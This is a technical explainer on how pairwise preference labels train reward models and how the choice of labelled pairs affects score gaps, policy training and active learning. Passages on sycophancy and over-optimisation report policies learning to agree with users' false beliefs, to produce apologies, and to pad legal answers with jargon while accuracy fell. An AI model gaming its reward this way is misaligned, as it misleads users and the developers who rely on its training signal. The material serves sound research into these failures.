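# Preference labels near the decision boundary and their effect on reward models

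## How pairwise judgements become a reward model

A reward model is a model that gives an AI system's response a numerical score meant to reflect human preference. Developers build one because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. They collect many such choices, fit the reward model to them, and use its scores to train a language model, called the policy, or to select among the policy's outputs. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a language model to follow requests, collect preference data and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

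Careful human judgement is expensive, and developers often use it on borderline pairs, where the two responses are nearly equal. Pairs with an obvious winner get one quick label or none. This seems sensible for learning which response is better, since another label on an obvious winner adds little information. But a reward model's scores also indicate how much better a response is, and it is less obvious how this practice affects those differences in score.

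### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The policy generates two responses that both recommend blotting and cold water. Response A also warns about hot water, and response B is shorter. An annotator picks A.

The annotator may also have recorded how strongly they preferred one response. Lambert describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no tie option. In most projects, the developers then discard the strength and keep only which response was preferred. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) write the resulting record as a prompt, two responses and a label, which is +1 if the first response won and −1 if the second did.

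The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top that outputs a single number. It scores A and B separately, each together with the prompt, and training adjusts its weights so that A's score rises relative to B's. The policy then generates new responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the original policy. No annotator compares these new responses, so the reward model has to generalise from the jumper pair and thousands of others.

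### The Bradley–Terry formula

The usual bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians first used to rank competitors from the results of their matches. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the gap, meaning the difference between the two scores, and that the dependence follows the logistic function. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores:

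P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A curve that turns a gap into a probability in this way is called a link function. The formula applies to both the true gap, which describes people's preferences, and the learned gap, which the reward model produces. Much of the later argument depends on distinguishing the two.

To fit the model, developers minimise the log loss, which for a single label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice:

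loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

| Gap | Chance of preferring the higher-scored response | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if the label disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 | 2.31 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 4.02 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 6.00 |

The chance of winning flattens out quickly as the gap grows. It rises by 40 percentage points between gaps of 0 and 2.2, but by only about one and a half points between gaps of 4 and 6. To tell a gap of 4 from a gap of 6 using choices alone, someone would have to count rare dissents, which occur roughly 18 times in a thousand at a gap of 4 and two or three times in a thousand at a gap of 6.

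The loss favours a finite gap in reward only when judges disagree. Suppose many people judge the same pair and a share p of them prefer A. The average loss is then lowest when the learned gap equals log(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.2 if nine in ten prefer A. If everyone prefers A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and only the limits of the network, the length of training and the evidence from other pairs limit the gap.

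Real datasets almost never contain many votes on one pair. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with public chatbot leaderboards, which use the same formula to rank whole models. On one leaderboard, users had made over 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so each model had taken part in more than 26,000 on average. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in exactly one comparison. A single vote can't show how often people prefer one response to another, so the reward model has to pool pairs that it represents as similar. If it pools a few hundred pairs, and people chose the more careful answer in 90% of them, it can learn a gap near 2.2 for the whole group. The learned gap for a clear pair therefore depends on which other pairs are in the data and how people labelled them.

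The logistic curve also requires an explanation of why annotators disagree. In Sun and colleagues' account, every response has a fixed underlying value, and every annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two responses before choosing the larger total. If the difference between those two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is a slightly different curve, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Either way, the account assumes that the biases have the same spread for every pair, whether the responses are close or far apart. That assumption is less plausible when annotators spend ten minutes on close pairs and ten seconds on clear ones.

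### What the labels leave undetermined

Because the formula contains only differences, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Scores of 3 and 0.8 predict the same 90% as scores of 103 and 100.8:

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant added to the scores could differ between prompts without affecting the loss. A response that scores 5 on a cooking question is therefore not necessarily as good as one that scores 5 on a legal question.

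Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, however, changes the predicted probabilities. Doubling them turns a gap of 2.2 into 4.4 and raises a 90% prediction to 98.8%, while halving them lowers it to 75%. The order of the responses stays the same, and a gap of zero stays at zero. A reward model can therefore pick the right winner in every pair and still have the wrong reward scale, which is the number of units of learned gap per unit of true gap. The scale might also be right for close pairs but too small for clear ones, and a test that only counts correct winners would miss this.

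### Two meanings of "boundary"

For a reward model, the decision boundary is the set of pairs with a gap of zero, where people prefer each response half the time. A borderline pair lies near this boundary and a clear pair lies far from it. These terms describe how two responses compare, not how good they are, so two excellent answers can form a borderline pair, and so can two useless ones. Lambert similarly points out that the chosen answer in a preference dataset is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown.

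People who work on AI safety often use "borderline" for something else: a single request or response near an acceptability threshold (the line between allowed and disallowed). In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, borderline uses are those near the threshold that the company's safety filters enforce.

Some projects collect both sorts of judgement. Annotators in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle personal information, chose between two responses and also gave each one yes/no labels for whether it leaked something sensitive or left out something the task needed. If both responses leak a home address and one also leaks a medical history, both fall below the acceptability threshold, but the choice between them may be very clear. If one response leaks a trivial detail and the other omits a useful one, annotators might split evenly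 on which is better while having no doubt about either yes/no label.

Pairwise labels alone cannot determine an acceptability threshold. Adding the same constant to every score fits the comparisons equally well, but it changes which responses a rule such as "block everything below 2" would block. Developers who want a threshold need labels on single responses, however much effort they put into labelling near-tied pairs.

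### Who supplies the labels in 2025 and 2026

Paid workers still label preferences. Anthropic reports that it engages workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data for both text and images among the material for reinforcement learning. It also says that conversations users rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button may be used in training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the model's post-training data. None of these documents gives the number of comparisons, the share that came from people, or the rule for choosing pairs. According to Lambert, outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models, and no open model has been released with both its full human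 preference data and the methods used to produce them. Lambert puts a small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with deliveries over roughly six weeks, which helps explain why teams limit their use of human labellers.

For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a large language model to act as a judge, using a public set of human preferences called HelpSteer3, votes from the comparison website Arena, and synthetic safety examples. The judge then supplied the reward for RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same method. Its judge writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, gives each a helpfulness score, and ranks them. The researchers ran it on every pair of responses sampled for a prompt. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), RLHF follows two stages of reinforcement learning, the first on tasks whose answers a program can check and the second on software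 engineering. It is meant to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction.

Researchers disagree about whether such judges are better than the older Bradley–Terry reward models. The NVIDIA team cites several studies in which judges generalised better and were harder for a policy to exploit, while Lambert finds that judges tend to score lower on reward-model benchmarks. Both findings could be true, since a benchmark of fixed pairs does not test what happens when a policy is optimised against the judge or reward model.

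When a judge scores responses for helpfulness, the gap between two responses is measured in points on the judge's own scale, and a two-point gap need not correspond to any particular share of human votes. A judge that must choose between two responses also cannot express that they are about equally good. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes the training of CompassMax-V3-Thinking, therefore lets its judge answer "A", "B" or "tie". During policy training, a response received a reward of 1 if the judge rated it at least as good as a reference answer and 0 otherwise, so a narrow win and an overwhelming one received the same reward.

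### Choosing pairs, taking care, keeping detail

Some of the work that Lambert surveys divides the labelling by difficulty, sending the hard items to people for accurate labels and most of the data to an AI judge. Some hard items are also borderline, but not all are. A pair of long proofs, one valid and one with a subtle error, is hard to judge, but experts who found the error would all choose the valid proof.

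Developers can also leave the choice of items to an algorithm. Active learning uses the current model to choose which examples people should label next, with the aim of reaching a given quality with fewer labels than random selection would need. Margin sampling is the form of active learning that picks the pairs with the smallest learned gap. With two options, it selects the same pairs as entropy sampling, which picks the pairs with the most uncertain predictions. A large language model can also replace the human annotators, as in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which compares several rules for selecting pairs.

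Talk of "focusing on the boundary" runs together three practices, and they act on different parts of the fit.

Choosing borderline pairs changes which comparisons enter the loss but not how people would vote on any given pair, so each label remains a fair sample of their preferences. The risk is that the reward model may infer the wrong preferences for pairs that nobody labelled. The selection algorithm can also pick pairs that aren't borderline, because it relies only on the gap between learned rewards. Early in training, the model may give nearly equal rewards to two responses that any reader could easily rank.

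Giving borderline pairs extra time, expert annotators or a second opinion reduces label errors near the decision boundary, but errors remain in the hurried labels elsewhere. When a pair is clear, a careless vote for the wrong response looks the same as real disagreement, and the amount of disagreement determines the gap between the two responses' rewards. If people label the close pairs and an AI judge labels the clear ones, the two groups will differ in the kind of errors they contain as well as the number. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels have little noise but more systematic bias.

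Recording clear pairs in less detail can lose information even when every label is correct. "A is slightly better" and "A is far better" both become "A", and a five-to-none vote looks the same as a three-to-two vote. Some methods depend on the strength of a preference. A margin loss, for example, trains the reward model towards a wider gap between the two rewards when annotators rated the pair as clearly different. Without the extra detail, these methods lack the information they need on clear pairs, where they would help most.

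A team can adopt any one of these practices without the others. It could pick pairs at random and send only the close ones to experts, or use margin sampling and treat every selected pair alike. If the team adopts all of them and the learned gaps are wrong, it cannot tell from the result alone which practice was responsible. Depending on the practice, the remedy is a broader choice of pairs, more careful labels on the clear ones, or a fuller record of each judgement.

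## Which uses of a reward model need correct score differences

Whether errors in score differences need fixing depends on how the team uses the scores. Suppose a reward model puts every response in the right order but shrinks the largest gaps to half their true size. A team that uses it to pick the best of sixteen drafts will still get the right draft, but training a policy on it may produce one that takes bad risks.

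### Picking the best of N responses

In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If the true scores of three responses are 0, 2 and 6, a reward model that scores them 0, 2 and 2.1 still selects the third. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, that no reward model does better at this task than one that ranks the responses correctly.

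Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the effect on each response. If U is the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than a given one, best-of-N multiplies that response's probability by

N · U^(N−1)

Best-of-N sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, not on the size of the score differences. With N = 16, a response at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, while a median response keeps about a two-thousandth of its original probability. Ranking errors near the top therefore do most of the harm, and they do more as N grows. Careful labels on borderline pairs help if both responses are good, but the effort is mostly wasted if both are bad.

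Developers also use this kind of selection to make training data, by fine-tuning the policy on the winning responses. If they choose a winner for each prompt, the correct order of scores is enough. If they keep the thousand highest scores across all prompts, they are comparing scores from different prompts, which may each include a different arbitrary constant.

### Training with a KL penalty

The RLHF penalty for drifting from the frozen original, called the reference policy, usually relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of new probability divided by old. A number β sets the price of drift:

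maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the new policy and π_ref the reference. The best possible solution has a simple form, which real training only approximates:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

For two responses to the same prompt, this gives

π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

So the learned score difference appears in an exponent. A constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels out. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A uniform scaling error therefore does little damage, because developers who try several values of β and keep the best will unknowingly compensate for it.

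An uneven error is different because it changes some score differences more than others. Suppose the reference policy generates three responses equally often, their true scores are 0, 2 and 6, and the reward model gives the third a score of 4 instead of 6.

| Scores | β | Worst response | Middle response | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 6 (true) | 2 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 84.4% |
| 0, 2, 4 (compressed) | 2 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
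| 0, 2, 4 (compressed) | 1.33 | 3.9% | 17.5% | 78.6% |

Lowering β to 1.33 restores the odds between the best and worst responses, but the middle response is then too common, and no value of β gives all three the correct probabilities.

Training on Bradley–Terry score differences can change a model more than intended, even when the differences are accurate. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, consider two responses that beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Most readers would hardly care about the difference, but with β = 1, training on the raw scores makes the second response ten times as likely relative to the first. This effect is strongest where the logistic curve is flat, which is also where the labels give the least information about the score difference.

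Wang and colleagues therefore transform the reward before training. They subtract the score of a reference answer, by default one at about the 85th percentile of the original policy's responses, and take the logarithm of the logistic function of the result. This cuts the factor of ten to 1.01. The transformation shrinks score differences above the reference answer and leaves those well below it almost unchanged. In their experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed reward gave better policies for the same amount of drift from the original policy. Compressing score differences among excellent responses can thus be harmless or even useful, but the same argument doesn't apply to the difference between a poor response and a disastrous one.

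### What normalising removes

Many teams rescale rewards during training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0, 2 and 6 become −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34. Scores of 0, 4 and 12 become the same numbers, because subtracting the mean removes any constant added to all the scores and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale.

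Normalizing the scores does not remove uneven compression. The compressed scores 0, 2 and 4 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Training on the true scores would push the middle response down, while training on the compressed ones does not push it either way.

Dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation can also remove real differences in how much the choice of response matters. If the responses to one prompt differ only in polish and those to another differ in whether they would poison someone, both sets of scores end up with the same spread. Shapira and colleagues centre the scores for each prompt but don't scale them when they calculate the effect of a KL penalty, so that a given value of β means the same thing for every prompt.

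*InfAlign* (2024) goes further and replaces each score with its rank among the original policy's responses, scaled from 0 to 1. Distorting the scores without changing their order leaves the ranks unchanged, so KL-penalised training on these ranks needs only the order to be correct. However, a disastrous response may receive almost the same reward as a merely weak one.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

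Training can be slow even with a reward model that ranks every response correctly. Razin and colleagues study reward variance, the spread of the scores that a reward model gives to the current policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses. If the policy's likely responses all score nearly the same, the reward model gives the optimiser little signal, even if it ranks them correctly. Their theorem gives a lower bound on training time proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold.

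In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against several reward models, using a separate, stronger reward model as a stand-in for true preferences. They made one of the reward models by shrinking the differences between the stand-in's scores without changing their order, so it ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. The ordinary reward models ranked only 59–66% of the policy's own pairs correctly, with variances between 0.31 and 0.63, yet training against several of them raised the true reward faster. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own pairs. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was highest, at 0.94.

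These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one designed to fail, so the exact figures mean little. The advantage was also temporary. In longer runs with an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

Multiplying all rewards by c multiplies the variance by c², but the reward models had first been put on a common scale, so the result is about uneven spacing between scores. A reward model can use most of its range for differences that the policy rarely produces and give the likely responses scores that are close together. The reward model trained only on the policy's own pairs had twice the variance of the one trained only on pairs from other models.

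### Risky answers

The case for correct gaps is strongest when the policy has to act without knowing how things will turn out. Suppose users ask about the dose of a medicine. The policy can answer from memory or tell them to check the leaflet. An answer from memory is right nine times in ten and scores +1, but a wrong one scores −10. Sending the user to the leaflet scores 0. The average score for answering from memory is

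0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1

so the safe answer wins. Now suppose that coarse labels, which record "worse" and "far worse" as the same thing, have led the reward model to score the wrong dose at −5:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = +0.4

The risky answer gets the higher average score, although the reward model still ranks the right dose above the leaflet and the leaflet above the wrong dose. The break-even point is −9, so a much milder compression would have had the same effect. Training can turn this small change in the average into a large change in behaviour. If the policy starts by choosing each option half the time and β is 0.1, it ends up answering from memory 27% of the time with the true scores and 98% with the compressed ones.

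The average matters because the policy can't distinguish the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. If it could, it would answer from memory only when that was safe, and ranking the outcomes correctly would be enough. Best-of-N avoids the problem only if the reward model can detect a wrong dose. If it can't, it has to score every answer from memory near the average, and the compressed loss then puts a risky response above a safe one, even though the outcomes are still ranked correctly.

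Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove a general version. They model a language model as having a set of strategies and a limited ability to tell which one suits each question. In one example, a compromise strategy is never the best on any single question but has the highest total value, and a standard method of learning from rankings selects a different strategy. The theorem covers every algorithm that learns only from noiseless rankings, even with unlimited data. For some set of true values, the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often real tasks resemble that case. Zhao and colleagues expect the problem mainly with cautious reasoning, such as double-checking a step, because it looks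 like wasted effort whenever the first attempt was right.

### Trade-offs between prompts and between goals

A policy has one set of weights, so improving it on one prompt may make it worse on another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare a model that fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt with a model that improves the style on two others. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, but if the medical fix is worth 100 and each style improvement 0.2, the first model is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the preferred model from data that shows only which response is preferred, and not by how much.

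The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a score difference from how often people disagree. Nearly everyone prefers a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Whitfill and Slocum point out that the model therefore gives both improvements about the same score difference. So a learned difference can predict votes perfectly and still be wrong for weighing one improvement against another. More votes on clear pairs would improve the prediction but wouldn't measure how much the difference matters.

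Adding the scores of two reward models raises a similar problem, because each model's scale sets its weight in the total. Even if the scales are correct, the sum may not give the intended result. Wang and colleagues describe a response that beats the reference answer 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another that does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their Bradley–Terry totals are the same. A developer who wants responses that are good on both measures would prefer the balanced one, and the transformed scores favour it by a factor of about 1.8.

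### Can rare losses decide an average?

Shapira and colleagues use "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with a user's false belief. They show that light training against a reward model increases sycophancy when agreeing responses have a higher average score than correcting ones. They also prove that annotators can prefer the agreeing response in most comparisons even when agreeing responses have the lower average score, because a few of them can lose by enough to outweigh many narrow wins.

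The result is correct, but it shows only that such cases exist, and they can require extreme scores. Suppose all correcting responses score 0, and four-fifths of the agreeing ones beat them 87.5% of the time, which corresponds to a score of 1.95. Agreement then wins at least 70% of comparisons overall. For the average agreeing score to fall below zero, the remaining fifth must score below −7.8, which means winning less than one comparison in 2,400. If agreement wins 90% of comparisons, the same construction needs scores of about −44, or one win in ten billion billion, which no labelling project could measure. Rare losses are a realistic influence on the average when the overall vote is fairly close, but much less so when it is lopsided.

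Where these differences do decide the average, compressing them reverses its sign, and training then encourages the habit that the true scores would have discouraged. Shapira and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, but they found, using public reward models, that agreeing with the belief scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a false belief. Best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

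Heavier training (a smaller β) gives rare high scores more influence than the average score. Suppose every response of one type scores 1, while responses of another type score 10 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise. Training favours the first type, which has the higher average, when β = 10, but favours the second when β = 2.

### Why optimisation leaves the labelled responses behind

As training changes the policy, its responses become less like the ones annotators labelled. The exponential formula gives more weight to responses with high scores, including those scored high by mistake. Responses that were too rare to appear in the labelled data can become common.

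In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the original policy writes each of two ordinary responses 49% of the time and an odd one 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature, which is 1 for the odd response and 0 for the others. The rewards are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

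| Training | Share of the odd response | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.47 |

The reward model looks good on the original policy's responses because it ranks the two common ones correctly. The policy improves with light training against this reward model, but heavy training ruins it. This is over-optimisation, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied systematically in 2022.

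Recent work still finds this problem. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a GRPO run on legal questions in which the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On 320 questions compared before and after the full run, 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

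True quality does not always decline under optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises an analysis in which it may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover, depending on how the reward model's errors relate to what optimisation favours. A KL penalty does not guarantee that quality will hold up. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), quality holds up under the penalty if extreme errors are rare enough and the errors are independent of true quality, but the declines that Gao and colleagues observed suggest that real errors are not independent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work in which collecting new labels as the policy changed slowed over-optimisation, with smaller gains in each round.

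Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculated how reversing the order of responses in different parts of the score range affects performance. Errors among the best responses made performance collapse under strong optimisation. A reward model that ranked only the top 10% correctly came close to the best possible result at moderate drift. The calculation keeps the overall distribution of scores fixed, so it covers errors in order but not stretched or compressed gaps between scores.

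Their experiments used an AI judge with a written list of criteria in place of a Bradley–Terry reward model. With the initial criteria, the judge agreed with a stronger judge on 66% of pairs from a weak model but only 40% of pairs from a strong one, counting ties as errors. Refining the criteria by comparing excellent responses raised agreement on the strong model's pairs to as much as 49%, and training ran longer before quality fell. This supports work on close pairs, since two excellent responses are often nearly equal. But a rule that picks pairs only by how small the gap is will also pick pairs of poor responses, and their labels won't be enough to tell how far either response falls below a good one.

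### What each use needs

In the table, "scale" means the reward scale, and "shape" means the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. For example, the scores 0, 2, 6 and 0, 4, 12 have the same shape.

| Use | Order | Scale | Full shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of N for one prompt | Yes, above all near the top | No | No, if the reward model can recognise the outcomes |
| KL-penalised training on raw scores | Yes | Only consistency across prompts; β absorbs a uniform error | Yes |
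| Training on rewards standardised within a group | Yes | No | Yes, within each group |
| Training on ranks | Yes | No | No, but the policy learns nothing about stakes |
| Choosing between risky and safe behaviour | Yes | No, if the error is uniform | Yes, especially for large losses |
| Trade-offs between prompts | Yes | Must match across prompts | Yes, and gaps must reflect importance as well as agreement |
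| Adding several reward models | Yes | Must match across reward models | Yes |
| Predicting the share of people who prefer a response | Yes | Yes | Yes; calibration tests check this |
| Blocking responses below a fixed score | Yes, across prompts | Yes, unless developers set the cut-off on the learned scores | Only near the cut-off, plus a zero point that pairwise labels cannot supply |

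## Choosing which pairs people should label

Ten responses to a single prompt make 45 pairs, so a team that can afford 10,000 labels may have millions of pairs to choose from. Which pairs to label depends on whether the reward model only has to rank responses correctly or also has to get the size of the gaps between their scores right. Labels that settle the order of two close responses reveal little about the size of large gaps.

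### Five selection rules

Active learning for reward models works in rounds. A team trains a reward model on the labels it has, generates a pool of candidate pairs, ranks them by some rule, and sends the top few hundred to annotators. It then adds the new labels and trains the model again. Methods differ mainly in the ranking rule.

Imagine a pool of four pairs and three reward models that differ only in their random starting weights:

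| Pair | Gap according to models 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| Two near-identical answers | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| A thorough answer and a brief one | −2.0, 0.1, 2.2 |
| A correct answer and a flawed one | 2.3, 2.4, 2.5 |
| A good answer and gibberish | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 |

Random selection gives every pair the same chance of being labelled. It takes almost no computation, and the labelled pairs have, on average, the same mix of close and clear cases as the pool.

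Margin sampling, or the equivalent entropy sampling, selects the pairs with the smallest learned reward gaps. A team using it with model 2 would pick both the near-identical answers and the thorough-versus-brief pair, and would have no way to tell which pair is more useful to label.

The opposite rule selects the pair with the largest predicted gap, which here is the good answer and the gibberish. Most of these labels will confirm the model's predictions, but a few may reveal pairs where the model is wrong with high confidence, and those produce the largest corrections in training.

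Selection by disagreement needs several models, or one model that represents its own uncertainty. It favours pairs on which the models make confident but conflicting predictions. Suppose three models each predict the chance that people will prefer the first answer in a pair. For two near-identical answers, all three predict about 52%, so they agree that the pair is close, and another vote would change little. For a thorough answer and a brief one, they predict 12%, 52% and 90%, and a few votes would show which of them is wrong. Unlike margin sampling, this rule can separate pairs that people find close from pairs that the model hasn't learned to predict. It can still waste labels, because many pairs in a batch may depend on the same unresolved question. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) found that a naive version picked such redundant pairs, and their corrected method cut the number of labels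 needed by 33–68%.

D-optimal design, a method from the statistics of planning experiments, scores a whole batch of pairs at once. It picks the batch that most reduces uncertainty about the reward model's weights, as measured by Fisher information.

### How much a label reveals

The network inside a reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, called features, and the final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If φ(A) and φ(B) are the two lists and w the weights, the gap is w · (φ(A) − φ(B)). Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, hold the features fixed while choosing pairs. That turns the problem into ordinary logistic regression, for which the Fisher information is

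I = Σ p(1 − p) · (φ(A) − φ(B)) (φ(A) − φ(B))ᵀ

The sum runs over the labelled pairs, and p is the chance that people prefer A. With enough labels, the inverse of the resulting matrix approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights, so more information means more precise weights. The team doesn't know p in advance, so it uses the current model's prediction.

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a single vote. It is 0.25 for an exact tie, 0.076 at a gap of 2.4 and 0.0025 at a gap of 6. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which we learn little about either player. Choosing pairs by this factor alone would favour borderline ones.

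The other factor is the spread of the features, which grows as the two responses become less alike. Two near-identical answers have almost the highest possible p(1 − p), but their features barely differ, so a label on them adds almost no information. Margin sampling accounts for p(1 − p) but ignores the spread.

D-optimal design maximises the determinant of I, which is zero whenever the labels give no information about some combination of the weights. For example, a reward might be accuracy plus friendliness, with a true weight of 1 on each. In some pairs, A is 3 points more accurate and 3 points less friendly, so the true gap is zero. Votes on these pairs show whether a point of accuracy is worth a point of friendliness, but not how large the two weights are, because doubling both would still give a gap of zero. In other pairs, A is 1.2 points better on both features, so the gap is 2.4.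 Votes on these show the overall size of the weights but not how one feature trades off against the other. With ten labels, the determinant is zero if all ten go to the same type of pair and highest if each type gets five.

### What borderline pairs cannot teach

The accuracy and friendliness example is a case of a general limit. Assume that the team already knows which response is better in each pair, and by how much relative to other pairs, but not the reward scale. Write the scale as s, with a true value of 1, so that the chance of preferring A is the logistic function of s · gap. If the label is 1 when A wins and 0 when B wins, the log-likelihood of one label changes with s at the rate

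(label − p) · gap

The Fisher information about s is the variance of this quantity:

information about scale = gap² · p(1 − p)

| True gap | p | p(1 − p) | Information about scale | Labels needed to estimate the scale to within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.010 | 10,100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.439 | 230 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.283 | 350 |
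| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 0.089 | 1,130 |

(Here "within 10%" means a standard error of 10%.)

A label gives no information about scale at an exact tie and the most near a gap of 2.4, where about 92% of people choose the better response. One label there gives as much information as about 44 labels at a gap of 0.2. Even at a gap of 6, where the better response is obvious, a label gives about nine times as much information as one at a gap of 0.2. Varied features don't help, because they enter the formula only through the gap.

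This is compatible with the usual argument for labeling borderline pairs. With a hundred votes per pair, the standard error is 0.20 for a true gap of 0.2 and 0.36 for a true gap of 2.4, so the near tie gives the more precise estimate in absolute terms. But reward scale is a ratio, so the relevant measure is the error relative to the gap, which is 100% for the near tie and only 15% for the clearer pair.

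The table is also accurate only if one scale holds everywhere. If a reward model compresses large gaps but leaves small ones unchanged, labels on pairs with a gap of 2.4 will not show that a gap of 6 has shrunk to 4. Only labels on very clear pairs can show this directly, and the evidence comes from a handful of dissenting votes. A team that labels only near ties is worse off because it must rely on how the network extrapolates for every large gap.

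### Correct signs or precise gaps

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for labeling near ties. They want a reward model that, with high probability, correctly predicts the winner of every pair in the pool, using as few labels as possible. They object that standard designs, including D-optimal, keep reducing uncertainty about pairs whose winner is already clear.

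Their simpler algorithm gives each pair a confidence interval for its gap and ranks pairs by

half-width of the interval − |estimated gap|

If the interval for a pair runs from 2 to 6, the score is half the interval's width minus its midpoint's distance from zero, or 2 − 4 = −2. The algorithm does not select this pair for labeling because the whole interval is above zero. An interval from −0.3 to 0.5 scores 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so that pair takes priority even though its interval is much narrower.

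Zhao and Jun show how many labels this can save when there are d unrelated pairs, all with a gap of 1 except one with a small gap ε. A method that reduces every pair's uncertainty equally labels all the pairs about as often as the hardest one needs, so the number of labels grows like d/ε². With their method, it grows like d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, their method needs 200 labels instead of 10,000.

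They tested the algorithm on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, training only a final layer on top of a frozen language model and requesting labels in batches of 50. Across 50 runs, the algorithm predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection, margin sampling, D-optimal design and two other methods. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while margin sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. The resulting reward models also tended to pick better responses out of eight, as scored by two other reward models, though some confidence intervals included zero.

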